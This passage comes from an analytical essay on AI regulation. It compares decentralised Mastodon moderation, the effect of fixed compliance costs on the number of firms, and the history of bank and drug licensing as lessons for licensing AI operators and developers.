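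Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion*, studied a year of blocks on Mastodon among 5,413 instances. Of these, 932 blocked others and 4,848 were blocked at least once. The sample probably overstates how common blocking is, because it excludes instances that don't appear in the blocking records. The researchers conclude that Mastodon isolates rule-breakers without central control. Part of their evidence is a simulation in which information spread more easily from the instances that did the blocking than from those they mostly blocked.

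*The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw, 2024) examined 214 blocks and compared the behaviour of 661 accounts that had lost contacts with that of similar accounts that had not. People on the blocked servers posted less afterwards, while people on the blocking servers posted as much as before. The study found no sign that anyone's posts became less toxic, perhaps because users often don't learn that a block has happened, let alone why. Blocking therefore harms the server that does it very little, but it punishes the blocked server's innocent users along with the guilty.

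The operator of a blocked server can ask for another chance but has no higher authority to appeal to. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) reports that some administrators publish their blocklists and that a few of these lists have spread widely. The maintainer of a popular list can cut a server off from much of the network without having any formal role in it.

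### Thousands of servers, but a few large ones

Early on, most Mastodon users were on a small minority of its servers. *Challenges in the Decentralised Web* (Raman, Joglekar and colleagues, 2019) collected data on 4,328 servers between April 2017 and July 2018, and found that the largest 5 percent had 90.6 percent of the users. (According to its summary, 10 percent of servers hosted almost half of the users, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.) The pattern continued when people left Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) traced migrants to 2,879 servers, but nearly 96 percent of the migrants had joined one of the largest quarter.

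Hosting for these servers is concentrated too. In Raman's data, three networks hosted 62 percent of users. Amazon, the largest of the three, hosted more than 30 percent of users but only 6 percent of instances. *Where is all of the fediverse?*, a January 2024 post by the blogger benjojo, traced servers to the companies that actually housed them and found that one German firm, Hetzner, hosted over 51 percent of the fediverse's users. That share alone puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for hosting above 2,600. benjojo was not very worried, because the servers have different owners who can each move to another host.

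Many of Mastodon's operators were also unreliable. Raman and colleagues found that the average instance was down 10.95 percent of the time, compared with 1.25 percent for Twitter in 2007, when it was notorious for failing. About a fifth of instances disappeared for good within 15 months. On one day, 105 went offline together because their security certificates, all from the same free supplier, had expired. A hospital would need a far more reliable service, and a federation that required that reliability would lose some of its volunteers.

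### The nearest things in AI

There seems to be no large AI federation of this kind in 2026, but the market for hosting open-weight models has some of its features. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) found that 82 of the 103 suppliers it tracked on OpenRouter had traffic in late August, though it counts some companies' services as separate suppliers. OpenRouter covers only part of the market. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that its data leave out large companies with their own contracts.

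The hosts compete hard. A study by He and colleagues found that the most expensive host of a model could charge 8.8 times as much as the cheapest, and that customers who paid more generally got faster answers. But the hosts have no common duty to keep logs, and they can't expel one another. Customers can only switch hosts. FACET, a program designed by He and colleagues, does this automatically. It sends a host real work only after the host has passed tests on that kind of task, and stops if the quality drops. A federation could use a similar program, as long as it also checked the automated judge against questions with known answers, since a biased judge could certify a bad host.

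Some developers sell proprietary models through several clouds. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) cites GPT-4o, which customers could buy from OpenAI or through Microsoft's Azure. Vantage lists Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS as separate suppliers. The developer's contracts set common rules for the clouds, and the developer can stop supplying a cloud that breaks them. These arrangements give customers a choice of seller, but the sellers are mostly technology giants, and the arrangements don't create many independent operators.

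### An expelled member keeps the model

A shop that can no longer take card payments may lose most of its customers. But if the federation expels the firm that runs the tenants' letter service, the firm still has its copy of the model and can run the service the next day. Mastodon's servers need one another for an audience, whereas the firm doesn't need the hospital for anything.

Membership therefore has to be worth something. Insurers could charge members less, or the city could refer tenants only to services with a valid certificate. An expelled firm would then lose money, though the threat of expulsion would do little to stop a swindler who had never joined.

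The members could also divide the model's parameters among themselves so that none of them can run it alone. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses this technique, called model splitting, but describes relatively little research on using it for shared control. Splitting the model would make the members dependent on one another. If the city's computers failed, the hospital might not be able to summarise its patients' notes.

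### Who controls the federation?

Bluesky, another rival to Twitter, shows how much power a company can keep in a network that looks decentralised. Its users can choose additional moderation services, but the company enforces its own baseline rules across the network, according to *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe* (2026). The company also develops the underlying protocol and has run the directory of user accounts, though *Bluesky, decentralisation, and the distribution of power* reports that the company has been working to hand it over to another organisation.

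The developer of a shared AI model would have similar power, because it decides what the next version can do, on what terms others may use it, and whether to publish it. Members could keep the old version, but might have to fix its faults themselves. A federation that approved several models would depend less on any one developer, and a single flaw would be less likely to make every member fail together. It would have to pay for more testing, though.

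Large members could also dominate. Suppose the ten biggest hospitals each pay $150,000 of the $3 million budget. If votes are proportional to fees, those ten have half the votes, and with one ally they can require every member to have a security team on call all night. The hospitals already have such teams, but the six-person firm does not. If every member has one vote, the small firms can outvote the hospitals, which may then leave and stop paying fees. The federation could require a majority under both voting systems for any rule that raises the cost of membership. Legislators could also give applicants the same rights to join and to appeal that they would have under a licence without a quota.

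Large members are also harder to expel. A Mastodon administrator who blocked the largest instance would cut their users off from many of the people they follow. An AI federation that expelled the ten hospitals would lose half its income.

### Who pays the tenant?

If a tenant loses her home because the firm's letter gave the wrong deadline, the companies may blame one another, as with the pharmacy's overdose. Here they can also point out that the federation had certified the service. *Medical world models in healthcare* warns that federated learning does not settle who is responsible for later errors. Federated deployment doesn't either, unless the members agree beforehand on who is responsible.

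They could adapt Visa's rule for acquirers. The firm would pay the tenant first and then recover the money from whoever the tests and logs showed to be at fault. If the firm couldn't pay, a fund that all members contributed to would. Members would have a financial reason to watch one another, but also a reason to reject applicants with little money.

Their agreement would not bind a developer that hadn't signed it. If the fault was in the model, the members might have to compensate the tenant for a mistake that only the developer could have prevented.

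## Do fixed compliance costs drive out small operators?

The tenants' letter service can pay its federation $1,000 a year because 299 other members share the cost. A small operator outside a federation has to pay the full cost of meeting a legal duty itself. Critics of AI regulation expect such costs to drive out small companies and leave the market to the largest ones, and legislators reply that they can exempt the small ones. Both sides accept that the same cost burdens a small firm more than a large one. They disagree about whether compliance costs are large enough, relative to a firm's other costs, to close many firms, and about whether exempting small firms would also exempt dangerous systems.

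### How a fixed cost limits the number of firms

The standard economic model of this problem has n identical firms selling the same service. The price is P = a − bQ, where Q is the total number of units sold, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is how much the price falls with each extra unit. Each firm pays c for every unit it sells, plus a fixed cost F to be in business. It decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given, and new firms enter as long as they can cover their costs.

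A firm that sells one more unit gains the margin P − c but loses b on each of the q units it already sells, so it stops expanding when P − c = bq. The firms together sell nq units, so the margin is also a − c − bnq. Setting the two expressions equal gives q = (a − c)/(b(n + 1)).

Before paying its fixed cost, each firm earns its margin times its sales, which is bq². It stays in business if this is at least F. Putting in the value of q and solving for n gives

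n = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1, rounded down.

Let a − c = 100, b = 1 and F = 100. Then n = 100/10 − 1 = 9. Each of the nine firms sells 10 units at a margin of 10 and earns 100, just enough to pay the fixed cost.

Now suppose a new law makes every firm file a safety report that costs 44. The fixed cost rises to 144, and 100/12 − 1 = 7.33, so seven firms remain. If the state instead charged 4.4 for every unit sold, each of the nine firms would also pay 44 at first. But the charge would raise the cost per unit, so a − c would fall to 95.6. Then 95.6/10 − 1 = 8.56, so eight firms would remain.

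| | Firms | Concentration index | Price above the original unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new duty | 9 | 1,111 | 10.0 |
| Fixed cost of 44 | 7 | 1,429 | 12.5 |
| Charge of 4.4 per unit | 8 | 1,250 | 15.0 |

A per-unit charge closes fewer firms than a fixed cost does, because a firm that sells less pays less of the charge but still owes the full fixed cost. However, the per-unit charge raises prices for customers by twice as much.

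The nine firms only just break even, so in this example any new cost would drive one out. Without the rounding, n + 1 is inversely proportional to the square root of F, so raising the fixed cost by 1 percent lowers n + 1 by about half a percent, and doubling it lowers n + 1 by 29 percent. A $1 million audit hardly matters to a developer that spends $3 billion on training. But an operator that runs somebody else's model may have fixed costs of only $50,000 a year, and a requirement that adds $50,000 a year would double them. The same rule could therefore close many operators without changing the number of developers.

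### What the model leaves out

All the firms in the model are the same size, so it can't show small ones leaving first. Suppose instead that their unit costs differ. A firm with a margin of 11 sells 11 units and earns 121, which covers a fixed cost of 100 but not one of 144. A firm with a margin of 20 earns 400, which covers either cost, and it gains some of the smaller firm's customers if that firm leaves.

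The model also assumes that the rule does not raise demand. If safety reports made customers trust the service enough to pay 20 more per unit, a − c would rise to 120, and all nine firms would survive the higher fixed cost. Another assumption is that each firm has only one product. If the pharmacy couldn't afford the duty, it would switch off its chatbot and go on selling medicines, so there would be one fewer operator without any business failing.

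The model also does not imply that nine firms are better than seven. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) showed that markets like this one attract too many firms, because a newcomer takes most of its sales from rivals while adding another fixed cost. In the example, the combined gain for customers and owners is largest with four firms. Anyone who uses the model to argue against compliance costs therefore needs another reason to want many firms, such as the danger that a few will capture their regulator.

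### Websites and their suppliers after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, is probably the best available test of how a broad digital law with large fixed costs affects small firms. It applies to firms of almost any size that handle the personal data of people in Europe. Firms had to work out what data they held, find a legal ground for using it and revise their contracts with suppliers. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

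*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside suppliers more than 27,000 leading websites used for advertising, visitor statistics and other technology before and after the GDPR took effect. A week after it did, the websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so the concentration index for suppliers rose by 17 percent, equivalent to losing about one in seven equal-sized suppliers. Companies owned by Google and Facebook gained the most.

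By the end of 2018 both effects had disappeared overall, but they lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. Perhaps the websites cut suppliers quickly because they feared early fines, then took them back when few fines came.

Johnson and his co-authors counted which suppliers websites used, and a supplier that lost some customers may have stayed in business. It may also have lost them for reasons other than its own compliance costs. Website owners can get in trouble for what their suppliers do with visitors' data, so they have a reason to keep Google and drop a company they know little about. Exempting small suppliers from the law would not have removed that reason. A hospital worried about being sued over an AI system might likewise choose the most famous host, even if a small host had no legal duties of its own.

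### The apps that left Google's store

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found larger effects. It tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store after GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

Losing a third of apps could matter little, because many have hardly any users. Janssen and her colleagues worried more about the apps that nobody launched. A developer can't tell beforehand which app will become popular, so halving the number of launches also removes some future successes. The researchers modeled how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, and estimated that in the long run the law would reduce both app use and the benefit to users by about a third. The estimate leaves out any privacy gains.

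The long-run loss is calculated rather than observed, because the data stop about a year and a half after the law took effect. The study also relies heavily on comparing the store before and after the law, because most apps were available in Europe and there was no obvious unaffected group to compare them with. From August 2018, Google's own rules also required new apps to be built for a recent version of Android, which may have discouraged some launches.

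The pharmacy's chatbot resembles one of these apps in that it is cheap to set up, may bring in no money, and is easy to drop. I expect evidence from apps to apply better to operators like the pharmacy than to frontier developers, whose other costs are enormous. But the GDPR also restricted how firms could use personal data, which many free apps relied on to make money, so some of those apps would have disappeared even if complying had involved no paperwork.

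### What complying with AI law might cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that the supplier of an average high-risk system, priced at about €170,000, would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to meet the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 to have the system checked. Together, these costs equal between 5 and 9 percent of the price. An operator would pay €5,000 to €8,000 a year for staff to oversee the system.

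Those figures leave out the largest fixed cost. The act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. In a study for the Commission, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that creating one from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, used these numbers in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) to estimate that a firm with €10 million in sales could spend as much as €400,000. With a 10 percent profit margin, that would be 40 percent of its profit. For a firm with €1 billion in sales and the same margin, it would be 0.4 percent.

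Laurer, Renda and Yeung replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that many firms already had a quality management system, and that a firm needed only one however many AI systems it sold. This lowers the total cost to Europe, but it doesn't help a start-up with a single product, which can't spread the cost over other products. The final act lets the smallest firms use a simplified quality management system.

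Under these estimates, operators pay much less than suppliers. But an operator that puts its own name on a high-risk system takes on the supplier's duties, and its costs could jump from a few thousand euros to a few hundred thousand. All these figures are forecasts made before the act was final. The high-risk rules don't apply until December 2027, so nobody has yet been able to measure what firms pay.

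A 2019 assessment for California's attorney general gives a better idea of how costs vary with size. It forecast that initial compliance with the state's privacy law would cost $50,000 for a firm with fewer than 20 employees and $2 million for one with more than 500. Larger firms have more compliance work, but it grows more slowly than their headcount. On these estimates, a firm with 10 employees would pay $5,000 per employee, and one with 1,000 would pay $2,000.

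### Why three states look at both computing and revenue

California, New York and Illinois avoid most of this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for large frontier developers. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), those duties apply only to developers that exceed both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, including affiliates.

The amount of computing used to train a model roughly indicates what the model can do, and a developer can work it out before training begins. Revenue indicates whether the developer can afford the duties. If the laws tested only revenue, they could reach any large company that trained a small model. A computing test alone could reach a start-up with no sales that had spent its investors' money on one big training run. Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a large company from avoiding the duties by moving its models into a subsidiary that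 earns nothing.

The exact numbers are partly the result of bargaining. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the computing threshold and dropped a plan for independent audits to answer opponents' concerns. The $500 million figure is therefore not an estimate of the revenue a developer needs to afford compliance, and it is generous, since even a $5 million annual bill would take only 1 percent of revenue from a developer at that threshold.

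A threshold can still distort decisions just below it. If crossing it costs $5 million a year, a developer with $499 million in revenue would lose money by earning another $2 million. A start-up could also cross it immediately by becoming an affiliate of a larger company. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but it softens the change slightly by giving newly covered developers 90 days before that duty starts.

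Each new state law can add another fixed cost, unless it requires much the same work as existing laws. New York's law originally differed a good deal from California's, but an amendment largely aligned the two, as Botero and Zweifel-Keegan describe in *The new frontier*. But New York and Illinois require reports of critical incidents within 72 hours, so a developer that plans around California's 15-day deadline will report too late for the other two.

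### What an exemption gives up

California's legislators exempted smaller companies but acknowledged in the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from these companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. KPMG thinks that only a few companies meet the law's thresholds now but that the number could grow quickly by 2030. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in carrying out the law.

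California may now go much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists recommendations that include baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. If legislators required this testing of every developer, small firms would face the fixed cost that the present law spares them. Legislators could instead apply the standards to all companies and require independent tests only for the most capable models.

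An exemption also does nothing for accountability. It spares the pharmacy any cost, but the authority is no better able to find it.

### The fight over 10^25 operations

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in October 2026 to the draft federal bill that Anthropic had written. The draft set the threshold for frontier models at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the states' figure. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him warning that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he argued that well-funded laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms and independent developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports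 that he put the threshold about 100 times below the 10^27 operations associated with leading models.

He might worry because a fixed compliance cost adds proportionally more to the cost of a small training run than a large one. An H200 chip running at 40 percent of its top speed on 8-bit numbers performs about 2.85 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 operations take about 3.5 million chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $9 million, which many start-ups could raise. A $1 million compliance bill would add 11 percent to the cost of that run, but only 0.1 percent to the cost of a run 100 times as large.

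Anthropic's own models make the gap look smaller. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the models it released in 2026, including some leading ones, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A threshold of 10^25 is therefore less than a factor of ten below some of the leading models, and a threshold of 10^26 is above them. The states' rules for companies would still cover a developer that has trained one model above the higher threshold, but duties that apply to each frontier model would not cover most of the year's Claude models.

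Sacks is right that more firms will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper, but their models won't necessarily be harmless. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, in two years a start-up could build a model as capable as today's leading ones using an amount of computing close to the threshold Sacks considers too low.

Adding the states' revenue test to a 10^25 threshold would answer his complaint about cost, since a start-up with a $9 million model and few sales would be exempt. But the start-up would be exempt no matter how dangerous its model was. The EU has a lower threshold than the American states and, as CSIS points out, can also designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. That lets officials regulate a dangerous model without burdening every developer of the same size, though a small developer can't be sure it will be exempt.

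### Measuring ability instead

Regulators might prefer to look at what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories base shared limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss misses what a model learns in those later stages. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Anthropic would rather combine several tests of the finished model and involve independent evaluators.

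Such tests would draw a more accurate line, but a developer would have to pay for an evaluation just to learn that it was exempt, whereas it can work out how much computing it used from its bills. The state could avoid this by offering a short first test for free and requiring the full evaluation only for models that did well on it.

### Sharing the regulator's bill

The smallest developer has the most at stake in how Illinois and New York calculate each developer's "pro rata" share of the cost of administering their laws. If five developers with $100 billion in combined revenue split a $5 million cost equally, one with $500 million in revenue pays $1 million, or 0.2 percent of its revenue. If they pay in proportion to revenue, it pays $25,000.

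Charging every operator an equal share works like the fixed cost in the economic model, while basing shares on revenue works more like the charge per unit. The drawback of using revenue is that a company such as Google would pay mostly because of its advertising. Officials could base shares on computing use instead, but then a developer with more efficient methods would pay less for an equally dangerous model.

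The regulator's fees may be small compared with what firms spend on their own staff and auditors. The EU's AI Act tells assessors to reduce their fees for small suppliers, but the supplier still has to prepare the documents. Competition among private auditors could lower prices, but possibly by lowering standards. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI made this criticism of Anthropic's draft, which would not require evaluators to have a licence. Stanciuc reports that he expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. A public testing service, funded by firms in proportion to their revenue, would spare small firms the auditor's fee without giving auditors a reason to be lenient. Small firms would still spend hours filling in forms unless the forms were shortened.

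## What licensing did to the number of banks and drug makers

Forms and audits make it expensive to enter a market, but a licence requirement also lets officials keep a firm out altogether. If that power always led to markets with few firms, there should be few banks and drug makers, since both have needed official approval for generations.

### Eighteen thousand licensed banks

An American bank needs a charter, which is a licence from a state or the federal government. To take insured deposits, it also needs approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The country had 17,901 insured banks and savings institutions in 1984 and 7,357 in 2011, according to the FDIC's *Structural Change Among Community and Noncommunity Banks* (2012). By the second quarter of 2026 it had 4,238, 76 percent fewer than in 1984 (FDIC, 2026). Banks needed charters throughout this period, so the requirement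 alone can't explain the fall.

Looser regulation explains much of the decline in the number of banks. Some states had long forbidden banks to open branches, so a company that wanted to operate in ten towns might need ten banks, each with its own charter. Once legislators lifted these restrictions, the company could merge the ten into one. Bank Director's *Has Consolidation Killed the Community Bank?* (2014) reports an FDIC study that found voluntary closures of this kind to be the largest cause of the decline. The old rules had kept the number of banks high by keeping each one small, but a town with only one bank gained little from the thousands elsewhere.

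The collapse in new banks is harder to explain by other causes. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2014) reports that more than 130 banks opened a year on average from 1976 to 2009, but only four opened in the six years from 2010 to 2015. *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry* (McCord and Prescott, 2014) attributes about two-thirds of the fall in the number of banks between 2007 and 2013 to this lack of new banks. Existing banks were failing or selling themselves at about the usual rate.

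Many people blamed the rules that followed the financial crisis. In 2009, for example, the FDIC began holding new banks to their approved business plans for seven years instead of three.

### Interest rates, regulation or technology?

Adams and Gramlich, two economists at the Federal Reserve, suspected that low interest rates were also a cause. A new bank has no older loans at higher rates, so its profits depend heavily on current rates, which had been close to zero since late 2008.

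The two economists used data on about 3,100 counties to estimate how the number of new banks depended on interest rates, local conditions such as population and income, and the banking laws in force. Their model predicted 136 new banks in 2006, close to the actual 145. With the economic conditions of 2013 but no other change since the crisis, it predicted 34, a fall of 75 percent. With the economic conditions of 2006 and all the other changes since the crisis, it predicted about nine, a fall of 94 percent.

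The two percentages add up to more than 100 because either cause alone could have deterred some of the same founders. If the economy stopped 75 percent of founders and something else stopped 94 percent of the rest, only about two of the original 136 banks would open.

That "something else" may not be regulation. Adams and Gramlich represented it with a variable that switches on in 2010, so it includes everything that changed around then, such as investors' greater fear of risk. They conclude that the economy alone would have caused at least 75 percent of the decline, and that regulation alone could have caused anything from none of it to more than 90 percent. The size of regulation's effect therefore remains almost completely uncertain, although the paper is often taken to show that regulation was not to blame.

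A better clue from Adams and Gramlich is that existing banks also stopped expanding into new areas at about the same time. Rules that applied only to new banks, such as the seven-year requirement, can't explain that.

Interest rates later rose above 5 percent, and small banks' income rose with them, but few new banks appeared. Jones, Myers and Wilkinson (2026), in *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation*, therefore attribute the lack of new banks mostly to technology. A large bank with a good mobile app can serve a town without opening a branch there, which leaves less business for a new local bank. In their model of the years since 1960, a typical increase (one standard deviation) in spending on information technology cuts the number of new banks by 88 a year, compared with 57 for a typical increase in the capital a bank needs to open and 34 for a typical increase in the number of pages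 of federal regulations.

The study's results may overstate the effect of technology. Technology spending has grown almost continuously since 1960, so its estimated effect could include the effects of anything else that grew steadily. The page count also covers regulation of the whole economy, not just banking. Still, the study finds that deregulation is unlikely to revive bank openings. Under 2023 conditions, a typical cut in both capital and pages would add 13 banks a year by the article's main calculation, or five or six according to its conclusion. From 1960 to 2006, an average of 185 opened each year.

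The capital a new bank must raise is a much bigger obstacle than the cost of applying. Adams and Gramlich found that the median state charged a filing fee of $3,000 but required $1.5 million in capital, and New York could require more than $30 million for a bank in New York City. A legislature that promised AI developers a cheap licence could still exclude most of them through the licence's conditions.

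### The applicants of 2025 and 2026

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which grants national charters, received one application in 2024 and approved none. It received 18 in 2025 and approved seven, according to the OCC's *De Novo Bank Charters* (2026). By 5 August 2026 it had received another 22 and approved 14. Those figures leave out state charters. Sagalow and Mangulabnan (2026) counted 33 charter applications of all kinds in 2025 and 13 in the first three months of 2026.

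Comptroller Jonathan Gould says in a statement from the OCC (2026) that regulators had spent more than a decade signalling that applicants "need not apply". He has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports his claim. Technology and population don't change enough in a year to explain a rise from one application to 18, but a change in officials' attitude could. This suggests that officials' discretion had been keeping some applicants away.

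But most of the newcomers are not replacing the banks that disappeared. Markets Media's *Majority of Bank Charter Applications Involve Digital Assets* (2026) describes a surge in applications led by cryptocurrency businesses, and some applicants want to be trust banks, which look after assets and generally don't make ordinary loans. By August, only one full-service national bank had won final approval from the OCC and opened, the first in five years. Even the 14 approvals in 2026 are few compared with the 116 in 1998.

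The FDIC now also decides on applications in two stages. Under its *Revised Procedures for Processing Federal Deposit Insurance Applications* (2026), a qualified applicant gets a contingent authorisation within 120 days and an approval within the following year. Founders can show investors the contingent authorisation before they have finished building the bank. Britain has gone further by letting unfinished banks open.

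### Britain's restricted licences

Before 2013, investors didn't want to put money into a new British bank until the regulators had authorised it, and the regulators didn't want to authorise a bank that had no money. Staff and software suppliers were also reluctant to commit.

The solution was "mobilisation", which means authorising a bank with restrictions while its founders finish setting it up. The Bank of England explains that such a bank can take no more than £50,000 in deposits across all customers. It needs a finished business plan, a chair, a chief executive and one other executive, but it can still be building its computer systems and hiring other staff. It normally has 12 months to finish, and may lose its authorisation if it doesn't.

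By September 2019, 22 firms had entered mobilisation. *How banks are authorised in the UK* (Senior, Cunningham and colleagues, 2019) reports that 16 of them had become full banks and four had given up because they found it too difficult. Britain was authorising about seven banks a year by then, including branches of foreign banks, up from 4.5 a year before 2013.

The improvement can't all be attributed to mobilisation, because regulators also reduced the capital that new banks needed and gave applicants more help. Baker, Finlayson and colleagues (2018), in *An evaluation of reducing barriers to entry into the UK banking sector*, found that the average decision time fell from 10.6 months to 7.3. Some founders told the researchers that the changes had encouraged them to apply.

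Market concentration did not fall as the number of banks grew. By June 2017 the new banks had only about 0.5 percent of lending and 0.8 percent of deposits, and Baker and colleagues found no sign that established banks were offering better terms in response. The new banks' customers benefited, since a two-year fixed mortgage from a new bank cost about a quarter of a percentage point less than a similar one elsewhere.

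The Bank of England (2026) lists 40 new British banks authorised since 2013, of which 12 were no longer authorised in November 2026.

The number of refusals is a poor guide to how strict bank licensing is. The Bank of England's *Decisions on applications to become a bank* lists 55 applications, 11 withdrawals and no refusals between April 2013 and February 2019. Only about a quarter of the firms that attend a first meeting with the regulators go on to apply, usually after one or two years of preparation. An AI regulator could likewise report that it had never refused a licence, even if most would-be developers gave up before applying.

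### What the 1962 drug law did

A 1938 law required American drug makers to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe, but they could sell it if the agency didn't object in time. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress also required proof from well-controlled studies that a new drug worked. Companies now had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it.

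In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from about 41 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 in 1963–70. He estimated that it would have stayed at around 41 without the 1962 law, based on the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size. He calculated that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

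Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that many of the missing drugs would have been useless. The second point is partly right, since the FDA re-examined medicines it had cleared between 1938 and 1962 and found about 30 percent of the products ineffective. But if 30 percent of the new drugs had also been ineffective, removing them would have left about 29 a year, still far more than 16.

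To separate the law's effect from other causes, *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had no such legal requirement during the 1960s. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the decade and about threefold in Britain. If American research would otherwise have followed the British trend, the law roughly halved its productivity, and something else caused the rest of the decline. Perhaps scientists had already made the easiest discoveries.

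Lacy Glenn Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, found that FDA regulation drastically reduced the research productivity of smaller companies. The largest companies also lost some productivity, but the sales they gained from weaker competition more than made up for it. A large AI developer could gain in the same way, which gives it a reason to support rules that are expensive for itself.

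The number of companies that launched new drugs fell by more than half between the late 1950s and the late 1960s. Yet the four largest companies' share of all drug sales stayed at about a quarter, because most sales came from older products.

### Relying on somebody else's trials

The 1962 law also made it harder for companies to copy a drug after its patent expired. For drugs approved after 1962, a copier usually had to run new trials to prove again that the medicine was safe and effective. These trials were expensive and exposed patients to an experiment whose result doctors already knew. By 1984, about 150 of these drugs had lost their patents but had no generic copy from another maker.

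The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let the FDA rely on its earlier decision about the original drug. A generic maker has to show that its product has the same active ingredient, strength and form, and that it can manufacture the product reliably. It also has to show that the product is bioequivalent, meaning it delivers the drug into the blood at about the same rate and to the same extent.

A typical test gives the generic and the original to a few dozen healthy volunteers and measures how much of the drug reaches their blood. The generic's maker then calculates the ratio of its result to the original's, with a 90 percent confidence interval. The whole interval must lie between 80 and 125 percent. A generic with an estimate of 85 percent and an interval of 78 to 93 fails, even though the estimate itself is within the limits.

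Congress compensated the original makers by extending some patents to make up for time lost in testing and approval. It also gave drugs with a new active ingredient five years of protection. For most of that time, generic makers cannot apply for approval using the original maker's evidence. Without such protection, a company might not pay for trials that its competitors could use immediately.

The model of identical firms with fixed costs shows why letting firms rely on earlier evidence matters so much. In the earlier example, each firm had fixed costs of 100, and nine firms could survive. If each also had to spend 2,400 on trials, only one could survive. If each could instead spend 300 on a test of equivalence, four could survive.

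Generics rose from 19 percent of American prescriptions in 1984 to 43 percent in 1996, according to the Congressional Budget Office, and have recently accounted for about 90 percent. The act contributed to this rise, as did states letting pharmacists substitute generics and insurers pressing patients to accept them, though those two policies could only help where a drug had a generic.

A generic drug tends to sell for less when more companies make it. *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (2019), by the FDA economists Ryan Conrad and Randall Lutter, found that a generic with one maker sold for 39 percent less than the original had. The reduction was 79 percent with four makers and about 95 percent with six or more.

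### Fees for factories and portfolios

In 2012 Congress began to charge generic drug makers for the FDA's work. The agency used the money to hire reviewers and clear a backlog of applications, which helped newcomers waiting for a decision. But each US factory that made finished medicines owed about $175,000 in the first year, however many drugs it produced.

Congress changed the system in 2017, after small companies complained. A company now also pays an annual fee that depends on how many approved generics it has. In the first year, a company with 20 or more paid about $1.59 million, one with 6 to 19 paid 40 percent of that, and one with five or fewer paid 10 percent. This helped the smallest companies, but gaining a sixth approval raised a company's fee from $159,000 to $636,000. The largest companies still paid the least per drug. A company with 200 approved generics paid about $8,000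 for each, compared with about $32,000 for a company with five.

Berndt, Conti and Murphy (2017), in *The Landscape of US Generic Prescription Drug Markets*, found that about 40 percent of the markets they studied had only one generic maker. They defined a market as one drug in one form, so a hospital can have only one supplier of a drug even when the industry has many companies. Fees may have reduced the number of makers, but companies were also merging, and three purchasing groups had come to buy around 90 percent of generics. Low prices can also drive out a maker that can afford its fees.

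### Which features would suit AI?

The systems for banks and medicines differ in what they license and in how they treat newcomers.

| | What needs approval | Help for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| US bank | The firm | Contingent authorisation, since August 2026 |
| British bank | The firm | Restricted opening, since 2013 |
| New drug | Each product | None comparable |
| Generic drug | Each product | Reliance on the original's evidence |

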